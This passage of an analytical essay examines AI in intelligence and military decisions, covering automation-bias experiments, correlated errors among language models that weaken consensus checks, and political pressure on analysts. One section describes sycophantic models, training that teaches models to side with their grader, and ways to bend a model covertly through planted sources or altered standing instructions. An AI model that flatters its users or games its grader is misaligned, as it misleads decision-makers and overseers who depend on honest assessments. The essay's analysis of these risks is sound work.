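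The last row is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues treat it as a measure of algorithm aversion, the rejection of good advice because it comes from a machine, and conclude that this was much more common than automation bias. However, the cadets' percentages are based on 516 rounds, which is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice that the design would have produced, about 524 (236 × 5 × 4/9). The 44.4 per cent therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI's advice matched a cadet's correct answer, so the cadet had no reason to switch. Much of the apparent distrust may be agreement, which makes the experiment weak evidence that officers reject good AI advice.

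The cadets switched answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the researchers called the adviser extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when they called it still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference. Chance decided whether the advice was right, so the label was worthless in the experiment. Kahn and colleagues still see the cadets' response as well-judged trust, which it would be in ordinary life. An agency that tells a president its system has passed extensive tests should expect the president to rely on it more, even if the tests did not resemble the crisis at hand.

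The experiment also leaves out two things that mattered at Minab. Each participant judged ten aircraft, so the experiment cannot show what happens when someone has to judge a thousand. It also measured only whether people followed bad advice, not whether they failed to act because a machine raised no alarm, the error that Bloomberg's sources described.

Earlier studies involved participants who were closer to the people who advise leaders. In a 2024 exercise about a crisis over Taiwan, run by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, participants slowed down to question the AI. In a study by Hughes and colleagues for the Alan Turing Institute that same year, British officials wanted strong assurance before acting on AI-assisted intelligence.

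Both findings are evidence against the idea that AI automatically hurries people. Unfamiliar advice can take longer to use because someone has to ask where it came from. But no real opponent takes advantage of delay in an exercise, and officials may accept less in a crisis than they want in advance. Participants may also have questioned the AI because it was new to them, in which case they will probably question it less as they get used to it.

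### Can AI give leaders more time?

Defenders of the continuity argument can reply that faster analysis should leave more time for checking. If a president has to decide within 24 hours and analysts need 20, four hours remain for questions. An AI system that did the analysis in one hour would leave 23.

Whether this happens depends on what people do with the time they save. In Iran, American forces seem to have used much of it to carry out more strikes. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that AI allowed them to carry out more than twice as many strikes a day with far fewer analysts, according to International Business Times Australia's *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War*. Sankar has an interest in making the product sound impressive, but his claim fits the table at the start of this section better than it fits the reply, because doubling the strikes with fewer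 people leaves less human time for each target.

AI can do some of the checking itself, though. After Minab, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and used more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World. A program can compare the date of every database entry with that of the latest satellite image, or check every set of coordinates for a school, almost as easily for 1,000 targets as for 10.

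Such a program finds only the kinds of error it looks for. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI which merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. He also said that militaries do not get features that protect civilians because they rarely ask for them. On this view, examining the results afterwards matters most.

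Human-run crises could be just as rushed. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The passengers would have lived if the crew had put more trust in the ship's automated combat system. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

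Long before AI, leaders also faced the prospect of having only minutes to decide. A Soviet ICBM would have taken about half an hour to reach the United States, and a president warned of an attack would have had less than that to respond. Kennedy, by contrast, had six days in October 1962 between seeing the photographs of missile sites in Cuba and announcing his blockade, largely because the Soviet Union did not know he had them. The time available depended more on the weapons and on secrecy than on how fast analysts worked.

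This history shows that leaders faced extreme time pressure before AI. But nuclear warnings were rare enough for governments to prepare special procedures for them, while AI could bring similar pressure to the hundreds of routine judgments that go into an ordinary estimate.

### What would settle the question

The Pentagon could start by publishing the Minab findings with a timeline showing how long reviewers spent on the school's entry, which warnings appeared on which screens, and whether anyone opened them. If the reviewers had plenty of time and simply trusted the database, the case would resemble the errors of 2015 and 2021. If they had only seconds, or had stopped checking because they expected Maven to do it, the case would support the argument that the problem is new.

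Agencies could also track what happens to the hours AI saves by using their records to compare how long people spent checking each assessment before and after a system arrived. If AI leaves people time to check, the time spent per assessment should hold steady or rise. A comparison of error rates with and without AI would need to cover all strikes or assessments, because a list of famous mistakes does not show how often either method goes wrong.

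Researchers could test the mechanism more directly by giving senior officials the same AI advice, with the same share of errors, at 5 judgments a day and at 50. Some officials would face an opponent who gained from every hour of delay, and some would have software to help them check. If officials caught nearly the same share of errors at 50 as at 5, the volume problem would be smaller than critics fear. If they caught a much smaller share even with the software, saving time on analysis would not be enough, and leaders would have to limit how many judgments they let the system make.

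## Do several advisers still count as several if they use the same AI?

A leader who has no time to check how an adviser reached a judgment can ask other advisers and see whether they agree. Disagreement is a sign that the judgment is weak, as it was over Soviet missiles in 1960 and Iraq's aluminium tubes in 2002.

Agreement among advisers is harder to interpret. The agencies agreed in 2002 that Iraq had biological weapons, but they relied largely on one source, Curveball. If three agencies ask the same language model to draft their assessments, a president may again receive three reports that depend on one source.

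### How much agreement is worth

Suppose a president asks three advisers a yes-or-no question. Each adviser is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, meaning that one adviser's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. All three are right 51.2 per cent of the time (0.8³) and exactly two are right 38.4 per cent of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. All three are wrong only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2³).

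If the advisers share a single source of error, they are right or wrong together, and the president might as well ask just one of them. If they share it on half of the questions and judge the rest independently, the result is the average of the two cases.

| Three advisers, each right 80% of the time | Majority is right | All three are wrong | Share of unanimous answers that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
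| Independent errors | 89.6% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Shared source of error on half of the questions | 84.8% | 10.4% | 13.7% |
| Shared source of error on every question | 80% | 20% | 20% |

Adding more advisers would not solve the problem. With a thousand, the majority would almost always be right on the independent half of the questions but still only 80 per cent right on the shared half, so its overall accuracy could not exceed 90 per cent. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a similar result for a more general model of correlated errors, in which the error rate of a majority vote cannot fall below a certain level however many AI models take part.

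Researchers usually measure shared error as a correlation, which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when they are identical. A formula from survey statistics converts *n* advisers whose errors have correlation *r* into an equivalent number of independent advisers, *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*). In the middle row of the table, the correlation is 0.5, so the three advisers are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones.

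### When every adviser uses the same model

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 small, freely downloadable models for quantities that people can only estimate, a task like counting Soviet missiles without photographs. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so thirty copies of a model counted as about 1.1 independent advisers. Averaging thirty answers typically reduced the error by 1.7 per cent, whereas averaging independent, unbiased answers would have reduced it by at least 74 per cent.

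The researchers then let the copies see one another's answers and revise their own. This removed 93 per cent of the spread between the answers but left the shared error almost unchanged. If each agency's position came from the same model, the agencies could likewise coordinate and reach agreement without making the estimate more accurate. Discussion does improve accuracy in groups of different models, according to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026).

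Real agencies would be less alike than these copies, which all received the same prompt. Each agency has its own analysts and some secret reports that the others don't have. But the more material the agencies share, the more they would resemble the copies in the experiment.

### Do different developers' models make different mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models and found that when two of them both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked among the wrong options at random, the figure would have been 33 per cent. Sharing a developer added only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered more, with better models making the same mistakes more often. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend.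 This is a problem for governments, which will want their agencies to use the best models even though those models are more likely to share mistakes.

Three studies from 2026 allow a direct comparison between developers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) put general, scientific and mathematical questions to 15 models from nine developers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers to a prompt.

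| Correlation between two models' errors | Same developer | Different developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, easier questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Models from different developers are only slightly more independent than models from the same developer, if at all. In Kohli's test, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a correlation of 0.60. Using different models still helps more than using copies of one. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's estimation test, the correlation fell from 0.91 within a model to 0.59 between models, with no clear difference between related and unrelated models.

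By the survey formula, Kohli's nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions and were wrong on 9.1 per cent of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02 per cent. Models can be expected to share some mistakes on hard questions, but Kohli found that how hard the questions were for people explained only a small part of the shortfall from nine to 2.2. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

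The problem seems to persist in newer models. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different developers, and found an average correlation of 0.56. Each model was right about 92 per cent of the time, and the majority answer was right 93.3 per cent of the time. On a second set of questions, the models averaged 71 per cent, and the majority answer was right only 68 per cent of the time.

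Even an accurate measure of how strongly each pair of advisers' mistakes correlate doesn't show how often all the advisers will be wrong together. Suppose three advisers are each wrong 20 per cent of the time and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. All three could be wrong together anywhere from 4 to 12 per cent of the time, depending on whether the mistakes of different pairs fall on the same questions. Chen tested 67 models from 21 developers on a set of mathematics problems and found that all of them failed on the same 5.2 per cent, more than twice what the correlations between pairs had led Chen to expect. That figure is imprecise because it rests on only 17 problems.

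Sometimes only a minority of models gives the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. A summary that gave a leader only the majority view would have left out many correct answers, as a president in 1960 would have done by ignoring the Army and Navy.

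These tests mostly resemble examinations. Spiro (2026) came closer to intelligence work in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* by asking three older models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to forecast 568 events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, but this figure is inflated because Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome. Suppose two advisers correctly say that each of ten events has a 70 per cent chance, and seven happen. Their errors match perfectly, although neither has made a mistake. The result shows that a second model added little new information, but it does not measure how much bias the models shared.

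### Three programs for launching an interceptor

Long before language models, engineers applied the idea of independent advisers to software. If several teams write the same program separately and the computer follows the majority, one team's mistake should do no harm. In 1986 researchers tested this with 27 programmers at two universities, who wrote software to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming threat. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict, even though the programmers had not communicated.

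Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Five coding systems running models from several developers wrote programs in three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed an initial screening. In a million test cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, 3.7 times as often as they would have if they failed independently. Many had made the same mistake. Asked whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, they checked the size of the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest one that contains them.

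Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed 387 times, while a group of three that followed the majority failed 131 times. More than half of the single-program failures came from one very poor program, which the other two members of any group could outvote. But the worst group still failed 419 times, mostly because its members shared errors. So voting protects a leader well from one bad adviser, but it is poor protection when most advisers share a misunderstanding.

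### Hill and Blair's artillery rule

Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, propose that military commanders rely on agreement between AI systems instead of explanations. Andrew Hill teaches at the US Army War College, and Dustin Blair is an Army officer. They begin with General Ulysses Grant's campaign against Vicksburg in 1863. Grant left his supply lines and marched deep into enemy territory. His subordinate William Sherman expected disaster but followed orders, and the city fell.

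Hill and Blair expect advanced AI to propose plans that look just as reckless to experts. An AI system can find patterns in more data than any staff could read, and it can practise against itself in simulations without copying human habits. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later recognised as decisive. Hill and Blair infer that the more creative an AI's strategy, the harder it will be for a commander to understand at first.

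They also doubt that explanations will close this gap. A system could give a comforting account that has little to do with its actual calculation. They compare this to telling a child that Santa Claus brought the presents. Commanders would have no time in battle to check such an account, and those who refuse every plan they don't understand may lose to an enemy whose commanders accept such plans.

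Hill and Blair propose a remedy modelled on artillery. A battery fires only when people who have calculated the aim separately get matching results. Similarly, several independently developed AI systems would analyse the same problem, and a recommendation would reach the commander only if they agreed. When gunners miss, they use the distance from the target to correct their aim. Hill and Blair would likewise treat disagreement between the systems as a sign of bias or bad data and have people investigate it. Both checks would run at machine speed, so people would spend time only where the systems differed.

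The rule would save a lot of time. If three systems produced 1,000 judgments a day with the error rates in the middle row of the table, they would disagree on 240. Ten people on 12-hour shifts could spend 30 minutes on each of those, instead of 7 minutes on each of the 1,000. But another 104 judgments would be unanimous and wrong, and nobody would look at them. If the systems' errors were independent, there would be only 8. Requiring agreement would reduce the share of wrong recommendations from 20 per cent to 13.7 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent if errors were independent.

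The measured correlations are close to those in this example, and developing AI systems independently does little to ensure that they make different errors. Two gunners who calculate separately can catch each other's arithmetic errors, but if both start from the wrong map reference, their results match and the shell lands in the wrong place. Similarly, three AI systems that read the outdated database entry for the school in Minab might all have classified the school as a military site.

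The comparison with correcting fire is also weaker than it looks, because a gunner sees where the shell landed, while a commander whose two AI systems disagree learns only that at least one is wrong, not which one or by how much. Disagreement is still a useful warning. In Kohli's test, the majority was right on 90.9 per cent of the questions with unanimous answers and only 63.1 per cent of the others.

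The remedy also fits badly with the problem Hill and Blair set out to solve. A brilliant and surprising plan is one that most advisers would not propose. If three independent systems each have a one-in-five chance of finding it, at least one will find it 49 per cent of the time, but all three will do so only 0.8 per cent of the time. When any of them found it, the plan would almost always go to a human reviewer, who Hill and Blair argue may not be able to understand it. The systems might do better if they judged one another's plans, since an expert can recognise a good idea they would not have had. But three systems that agree on a plan may simply have found the conventional one. Kim and colleagues cite research in which language models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's answers did.

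Vicksburg is a poor example of trust through consensus. Sherman understood Grant's plan and thought it was wrong, so a rule requiring the two generals to agree would have blocked it. He went along because he was under orders and, as Hill and Blair write, because he knew and trusted Grant, so the example instead supports trust based on track records.

### Would competing systems or people disagree more?

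Brenner thinks AI systems are unlikely to reach a consensus because they already compete within the US government. If they did agree, he argues, surprise would become more likely. Systems that hold different secret reports may well disagree more than models answering the same exam question. But the evidence that leading models make the same mistakes gives some reason to expect false agreement too. Brenner's claim about surprise is too broad, because unanimous answers are still right more often than divided ones. The danger is that when unanimous answers are wrong, nobody will have argued for the alternative or prepared for it.

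Human intelligence agencies also shared assumptions about Soviet missiles in 1957 and Iraqi weapons in 2002, so AI has to be compared with advisers who were never fully independent.

In the available comparisons, which are rough, people's judgments were more independent than those of AI models. Kohli estimated that ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, against 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. But Kohli defined the correct answer as whatever most of 100 people had said, so a mistake that most people shared would have counted as correct. Spiro cites earlier research that put the correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3. Neither comparison involved intelligence analysts, who read many of the same reports and often have similar training. A leader also needs to know whether advisers start from different assumptions, as the British and Americans did about Soviet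 ICBMs.

People who use AI may also become less independent of one another. Spiro looked for this in 179 forecasting questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. People's forecasts moved towards the forecasts the models would have produced, but their movement towards the truth could explain the whole shift. The study was too small to rule out a modest influence, and its forecasters were unusually skilled. Spiro also found that people's errors across five subject areas already resembled the models' errors before ChatGPT, perhaps because the models were trained on human writing. Five areas are too few to establish the resemblance, but if it is real, a human reviewer will tend to miss some of the same things as the model.

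The CIA journal article that described generative AI as a co-author recommends combining several models with human judgment, so that analysts do not all reach the same conclusion. This is sensible if agencies choose models that make different errors, not just models from different brands. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested different mixtures of five models on 113 forecasting questions. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model, but removing it hurt the best mixture more than removing any other model, because its forecasts differed most from those of the other leading models. The researchers, who work for the forecasting company Mantic, selected and scored the mixtures on the same questions, so the exact gains may not hold on new ones.

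Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, suggest a way to look for such differences without knowing how a model was built. They collected answers to open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how much space a compression program saved by storing two models' texts together instead of separately, a sign of shared patterns. After adjusting for the mix of characters in the texts, they found that the fifth of model pairs with the least in common had about half as much shared failure on separate tests as the fifth with the most. They have not yet shown that choosing models this way improves a group's decisions.

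An agency could also compare models' mistakes on questions whose answers it already knows. This takes more questions than measuring accuracy, because only the mistakes show whether two models fail together, and good models make few. As a quicker precaution, at least one agency could write its judgment before consulting any model. If the estimate also stated which model each agency had used, a president who read that three agencies agreed could ask whether any of them had reached that view without using a model.

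## Who can bend an assessment, and who answers for it?

Advisers can also agree because they all know what the leader wants to hear. Intelligence officers call it politicisation when someone bends an assessment towards the wishes of its reader or a political superior. People can also bend an AI system's answers, though by other means, and in both cases it matters whether anyone is accountable for the result.

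### How leaders put pressure on analysts

In March 2005 a general sat down at the laptop of Julia Curlee, a junior analyst in Baghdad, and edited the briefing she had prepared on the war. He changed "minimal progress" to "progress" and deleted a graph that showed attacks rising. He wanted a printed copy within the hour because he was about to speak to the president, and she printed it. Curlee (2026) tells this story in *What They Want to Hear* as an example of giving in.

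She thinks direct orders of this kind are probably rare, because they leave evidence. A leader can get a similar result by repeating a question until analysts guess the answer the leader wants, or by quoting only the reports that suit the leader's purpose. A leader can also punish analysts for an unwelcome conclusion, which affects everyone who hears about it.

Warner (2019) points out in *The Use and Abuse of Intelligence in the Public Square* that most of the literature on politicisation concerns pressure from above. The Trump administration says it is fighting the opposite problem of analysts who bend intelligence to suit their own politics. Analysts and policymakers often accuse each other of politicisation when they disagree, as the political scientist Richard Betts has observed (cited in Curlee), so an accusation alone proves little.

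### The dismissals of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the White House asked the National Intelligence Council, the intelligence agencies' most senior analytic body, whether Venezuela's government had directed the gang Tren de Aragua to invade the United States. The administration wanted to deport Venezuelans under a 1798 law that applies to invasions. Curlee, who relayed the request as a National Security Council official, recalls that the request's wording nearly matched the law's.

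The council concluded that the gang had not come at the Venezuelan president's direction. The chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, pressed the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, to "rethink" this conclusion, and he refused. In May 2025 Gabbard fired Collins and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her spokesperson said the aim was to end the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence, according to Defense One's *US spy chief fires intelligence leaders who disputed Trump's Venezuela-gang claims* (2025). Her office told the news agency AP that the two had opposed Trump, but gave no examples.

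The administration also revoked security clearances, without which an intelligence officer cannot work. It began on Trump's first day with about 50 former officers who had spoken publicly about Russian election interference. Gabbard's office said in *First 100 Days* (ODNI, 2025) that she had revoked the clearances of people who had "abused public trust for political purposes".

In August 2025 she revoked 37 more. According to House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2025), her memo accused the 37 of "some or all" of politicising intelligence, failing to protect secrets, breaching analytic standards, and otherwise damaging trust. She cited no specific evidence, KION reported, but wrote publicly that a clearance is "a privilege, not a right". Mark Zaid, a lawyer suing to recover his own clearance, said the revocations might have been illegal, according to Axios' *Trump administration revokes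 security clearances of 37 U.S. officials* (2025).

The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency also lost his job in 2025, after an assessment of American strikes on Iran contradicted Trump. Congressional officials were told the reason was a "lack of confidence", according to Northeast Herald's *Trump fires US Defence Intelligence chief after Iran assessment contradicts claim*.

Gabbard left in June 2026, and Trump made Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no intelligence experience, acting director. Trump said he had asked Pulte for an "immediate and needed downsizing" of the office, CNN reported. Within days Pulte had fired six people and sent 45 back to their home agencies. A source quoted in CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* (2026) said they had no tasks or outdated ones. But a senior official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Pulte had won the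 job by promising to remove weak staff and "deep state" officials whom the administration considered sympathetic to Democrats.

*Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026) reports that Pulte dismissed at least 21 career staff from the National Intelligence Council. In late July he announced a 30 per cent staff cut across the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*). Many Republicans and some former intelligence officials think the office had grown far beyond what Congress intended (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That is a reasonable argument for shrinking the office, but a weaker one for emptying the council that writes its most important assessments. By November Pulte's successor, Jay Clayton, was asking some of the removed staff to return, according to an NBC report summarised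 in *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings* (Lynch, 2026).

Retaliation is the more likely explanation for Collins's removal, given the timing of the 2025 dismissals and the lack of examples. But some of the administration's complaints have merit. Even Curlee, a severe critic, accepts that the CIA's review of its 2016 assessment of Russian interference identified real problems, including a rushed timetable. She adds that a bipartisan Senate committee had nevertheless endorsed the assessment.

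It is harder to show that the dismissals changed what analysts wrote. Curlee links them to the White House's apparent surprise at Iran's willingness to close the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, but she names no withheld forecast. An analyst too frightened to write a warning leaves no record of it, so the lack of a record doesn't show whether this happened.

### How people can bend a model

The hint experiments showed that a language model can produce the answers people want to hear, even though it has no salary or clearance to lose. Researchers call this sycophancy.

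Suppose a president thinks a claim has a 50 per cent chance of being true, mentions it approvingly, and asks an adviser who judges such claims correctly 80 per cent of the time. If the adviser is independent, agreement should raise the president's estimate to 80 per cent. Now suppose the adviser is a flatterer who agrees automatically in half of all cases and judges independently in the rest. The flatterer will agree with 90 per cent of true claims and 60 per cent of false ones, so agreement should raise the estimate only to 60 per cent. Disagreement should lower it to 20 per cent with either adviser, because the flatterer disagrees only when judging independently.

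A nervous analyst and a sycophantic model can distort an assessment in the same way, by leaning toward the president's opinion, but a specialist can rerun the model without that opinion and can't do the same with the analyst. This works less well if the president's view is widely known, because the model may have learned it from news reports.

Training can make the problem worse. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a person or program grades them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, investigated whether this teaches models to please the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one training run and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions sided with the grader more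 often. The run included no safety training, so the result may not hold for models that companies release.

The finding matters if an agency trains a model on its readers' reactions. If officials give higher marks to the model's draft briefings when they support existing policies, the model could learn to support those policies. Nobody would have to order it, and each official might believe that the favoured drafts were better written. Grading forecasts against events would avoid this, but would take much longer.

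Someone can also bend an assessment by changing the model's sources rather than the model itself. A foreign government could plant false stories on websites that an open-source intelligence tool summarises. Officials could produce a similar effect by removing documents. Curlee writes that the CIA retracted 19 finished reports on subjects such as white-nationalist terrorism and violence against LGBT people because, its director said, they had failed to meet standards of objectivity. Analysts who had read the reports would remember their contents, but a model that drafts new assessments from the agency's archive could no longer draw on them.

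The simplest way to bend an assessment is to change the standing instructions that an AI system receives before each question. Suppose an official adds "Treat exile groups' reports about the regime as credible unless another source contradicts them." This looks like ordinary professional guidance, but it could make every assessment of that country more alarming. Analysts who couldn't see the instruction might notice only that the drafts had changed. Gabbard's chief of staff, by contrast, had to press Collins personally, Collins could refuse, and the judgment became public anyway.

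| Way to get the wanted answer | Who has to cooperate | Who could find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Press an analyst | The analyst | The analyst and any colleagues who hear of it |
| Tell the model which answer is welcome | Nobody | Anyone who repeats the question without the hint |
| Reward welcome answers in training | Graders, perhaps unknowingly | Testers who compare versions of the model |
| Add or remove documents | Someone with access to the files | Anyone with a record of what the files contained |
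| Change the standing instructions | Whoever configures the system | Anyone allowed to read the instructions |

An official needs less cooperation to bend a model's assessment than to bend one written by a council of analysts. The interference may also be easier to prove afterwards, because instructions to a model are written and dated, while people can remember a conversation differently. But that helps only if someone independent of the official who changed the instructions can read the earlier versions.

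### When the supplier and the government disagree

Agencies buy their most capable models from private companies, which can change them, restrict their use or withdraw them. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). They later failed to agree on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to rule out using it for mass surveillance within the United States or in weapons that operate with full autonomy, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes.

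In February 2026 Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the company of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk. At the end of that month, American planners began the war with Iran using a targeting platform that included Claude.

The Pentagon had used two separate legal powers to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the company sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security, according to Kelley (2026) in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design"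 to stop the model doing work the Pentagon considered authorised, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the September ruling, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, still thought the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The September ruling stood at that point, so the Pentagon could continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

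The majority found that the fear of Anthropic manipulating Claude was reasonable, but did not find that the company had done so. Anthropic had openly stated the limits it wanted. But a customer would find it hard to rule out a hidden change, because nobody can read a model's purposes from its weights. An agency could compare a new version's answers with the old one's, which would reveal a large change but might miss one that appeared only in an unusual crisis.

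The case also shows that a government can put pressure on a supplier. If a company can lose its defence business by refusing one demand, it has a reason to accept the next, which might be to soften answers that a president dislikes. Nobody has shown that this has happened. An analyst who saw Collins lose his job has a similar incentive, but a concession by one supplier could affect every agency that uses its model.

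Outsiders controlled access to intelligence before AI. German officials decided whether the CIA could question the informant Curveball, and US agencies relied on him anyway. An agency can reduce its dependence on an AI supplier by running a downloadable model on its own computers, where no company can alter or withdraw it. The agency would have to accept a less capable model, and its own officials would still control the model's instructions.

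### Deeks's double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, examines who can check this sort of power in her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*. One box is official secrecy, which keeps most people from seeing how a government makes national security decisions. The other is AI, whose workings even people inside the government can't fully follow. In her summary for Just Security, also titled *The Double Black Box*, she argues that Congress, courts, government lawyers, inspectors general and whistleblowers already struggle to check secret decisions on the public's behalf, and that AI will make their work harder.

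Before an operation, an agency's lawyers ask what officials know, how they learned it and whether the law allows the plan. *Losing public law values*, by Deeks for the Miller Center, explains that lawyers may be unable to trace whether a model's training data included information that the government collected without a required warrant. Tracing the data is even harder if a contractor trained the model. A lawyer can ask an official which factors mattered to a decision, but may not get a reliable answer about which factors mattered to a model. Influence over operations then moves from lawyers towards engineers, who may have no legal training.

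Opaque AI systems also make it harder for officials to justify their decisions. Officials can already refuse to explain a decision to the public because the evidence is secret. If the decision relies on an opaque system, they may be unable to explain it even to a judge or senator with the necessary clearances.

Deeks suggests that AI also weakens leaks and friction between agencies, at least at first sight. One likely reason is that few officials understand the systems well enough to notice a problem. A leaker must know something is wrong, and an agency can't contest another's judgment without understanding how the other reached it. She warns that the small group able to assess a system may fall into groupthink. Leaks may be weakened less than friction, though, because a copied file of instructions would be better evidence than an analyst's recollection.

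Several of her examples involve no AI. In 1964 the White House falsely claimed that North Vietnam had attacked two American destroyers, and Congress gave President Johnson broad authority to use force. More recently, the office that oversees the intelligence agencies misunderstood how NSA surveillance tools worked and misdescribed them to the supervising court. Both cases support the continuity argument on secrecy. The surveillance error also partly supports her claim about AI, because officials who misunderstood a conventional system are likely to misunderstand a neural network.

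### The remedies and Patel's doubts

Deeks mostly proposes procedures, because people agree on them more easily than on substantive limits. Handrinos (2026) reports in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* that one proposal is for Congress to pass a law, modelled on the one for covert action, that would require the president to approve high-risk uses of AI in national security. Deeks also suggests regular reports to Congress, a joint congressional committee with permanent expert staff, a review process across agencies and an independent expert board. Allies and technology companies could also check the government, because it needs their help and they can see some of what it does.

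Faiza Patel, who directs a liberty and national security programme at the Brennan Center, accepts the book's diagnosis in her review, *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025). She thinks reports to Congress would be an improvement, but points out that existing notification laws assume separate, identifiable actions. A president can tell Congress about one covert operation, whereas an AI system may run all day and contribute to thousands of judgments. Congress would have to decide which of those judgments to hear about, and its members may lack the expertise to assess what they receive.

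Her objection applies strongly to intelligence assessments. A law that lists weapons and cyberattacks as high-risk could leave out a system that drafts key judgments, even though those judgments might lead to war. Patel notes that legislators may not even know whether officials used AI to produce an important report. Requiring disclosure of AI use in each estimate would be a small, useful reform.

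Patel also doubts that AI companies will restrain the government, since they have pushed hard for agencies to adopt their products. The Anthropic dispute, which began seven months after her review, is partly evidence against her view because the company did resist. But the government then excluded Anthropic, and the dispute was about surveillance and weapons, not the accuracy of intelligence.

She wants agencies to publish unclassified summaries of their high-impact AI systems. Congress set a precedent by requiring the government to review important opinions of the secret surveillance court for release, and the public has learned from those opinions how some programmes work. She also wants the offices that oversee AI to have minimum staffing levels and direct lines to congressional committees.

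The events of 2025 and 2026 make that last proposal more important, because a government that can dismiss analysts for an unwelcome judgment can also dismiss the people who inspect its AI. Deeks's expert board could follow the model of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose Democratic members the administration fired in 2025. The official who handles complaints about biased analysis works within the office that Gabbard and Pulte ran.

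Curlee proposes protections that would help with both. Congress would receive written notice when a director removes a senior analyst, and a written reason when an agency withdraws or substantially revises a finished assessment. The complaints official would report to the oversight committees, and decisions on appeals against revoked clearances would be binding. Congress could also require a written reason when an agency removes or substantially changes the instructions or files of any AI system that helps write assessments. Curlee admits that perhaps no law can restrain an administration willing to bend it.

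### Who answers for a mistake

When an analyst's judgment proves wrong, a committee can question the analyst under oath, and a superior can dismiss them. The analyst can also explain, apologise or resign. Fear of these consequences may encourage analysts to take care in making judgments and to be honest about them afterwards. None of these consequences has an obvious equivalent for an AI model. An agency can stop using a model, as it might ground an aircraft, but this is a precaution rather than a punishment.

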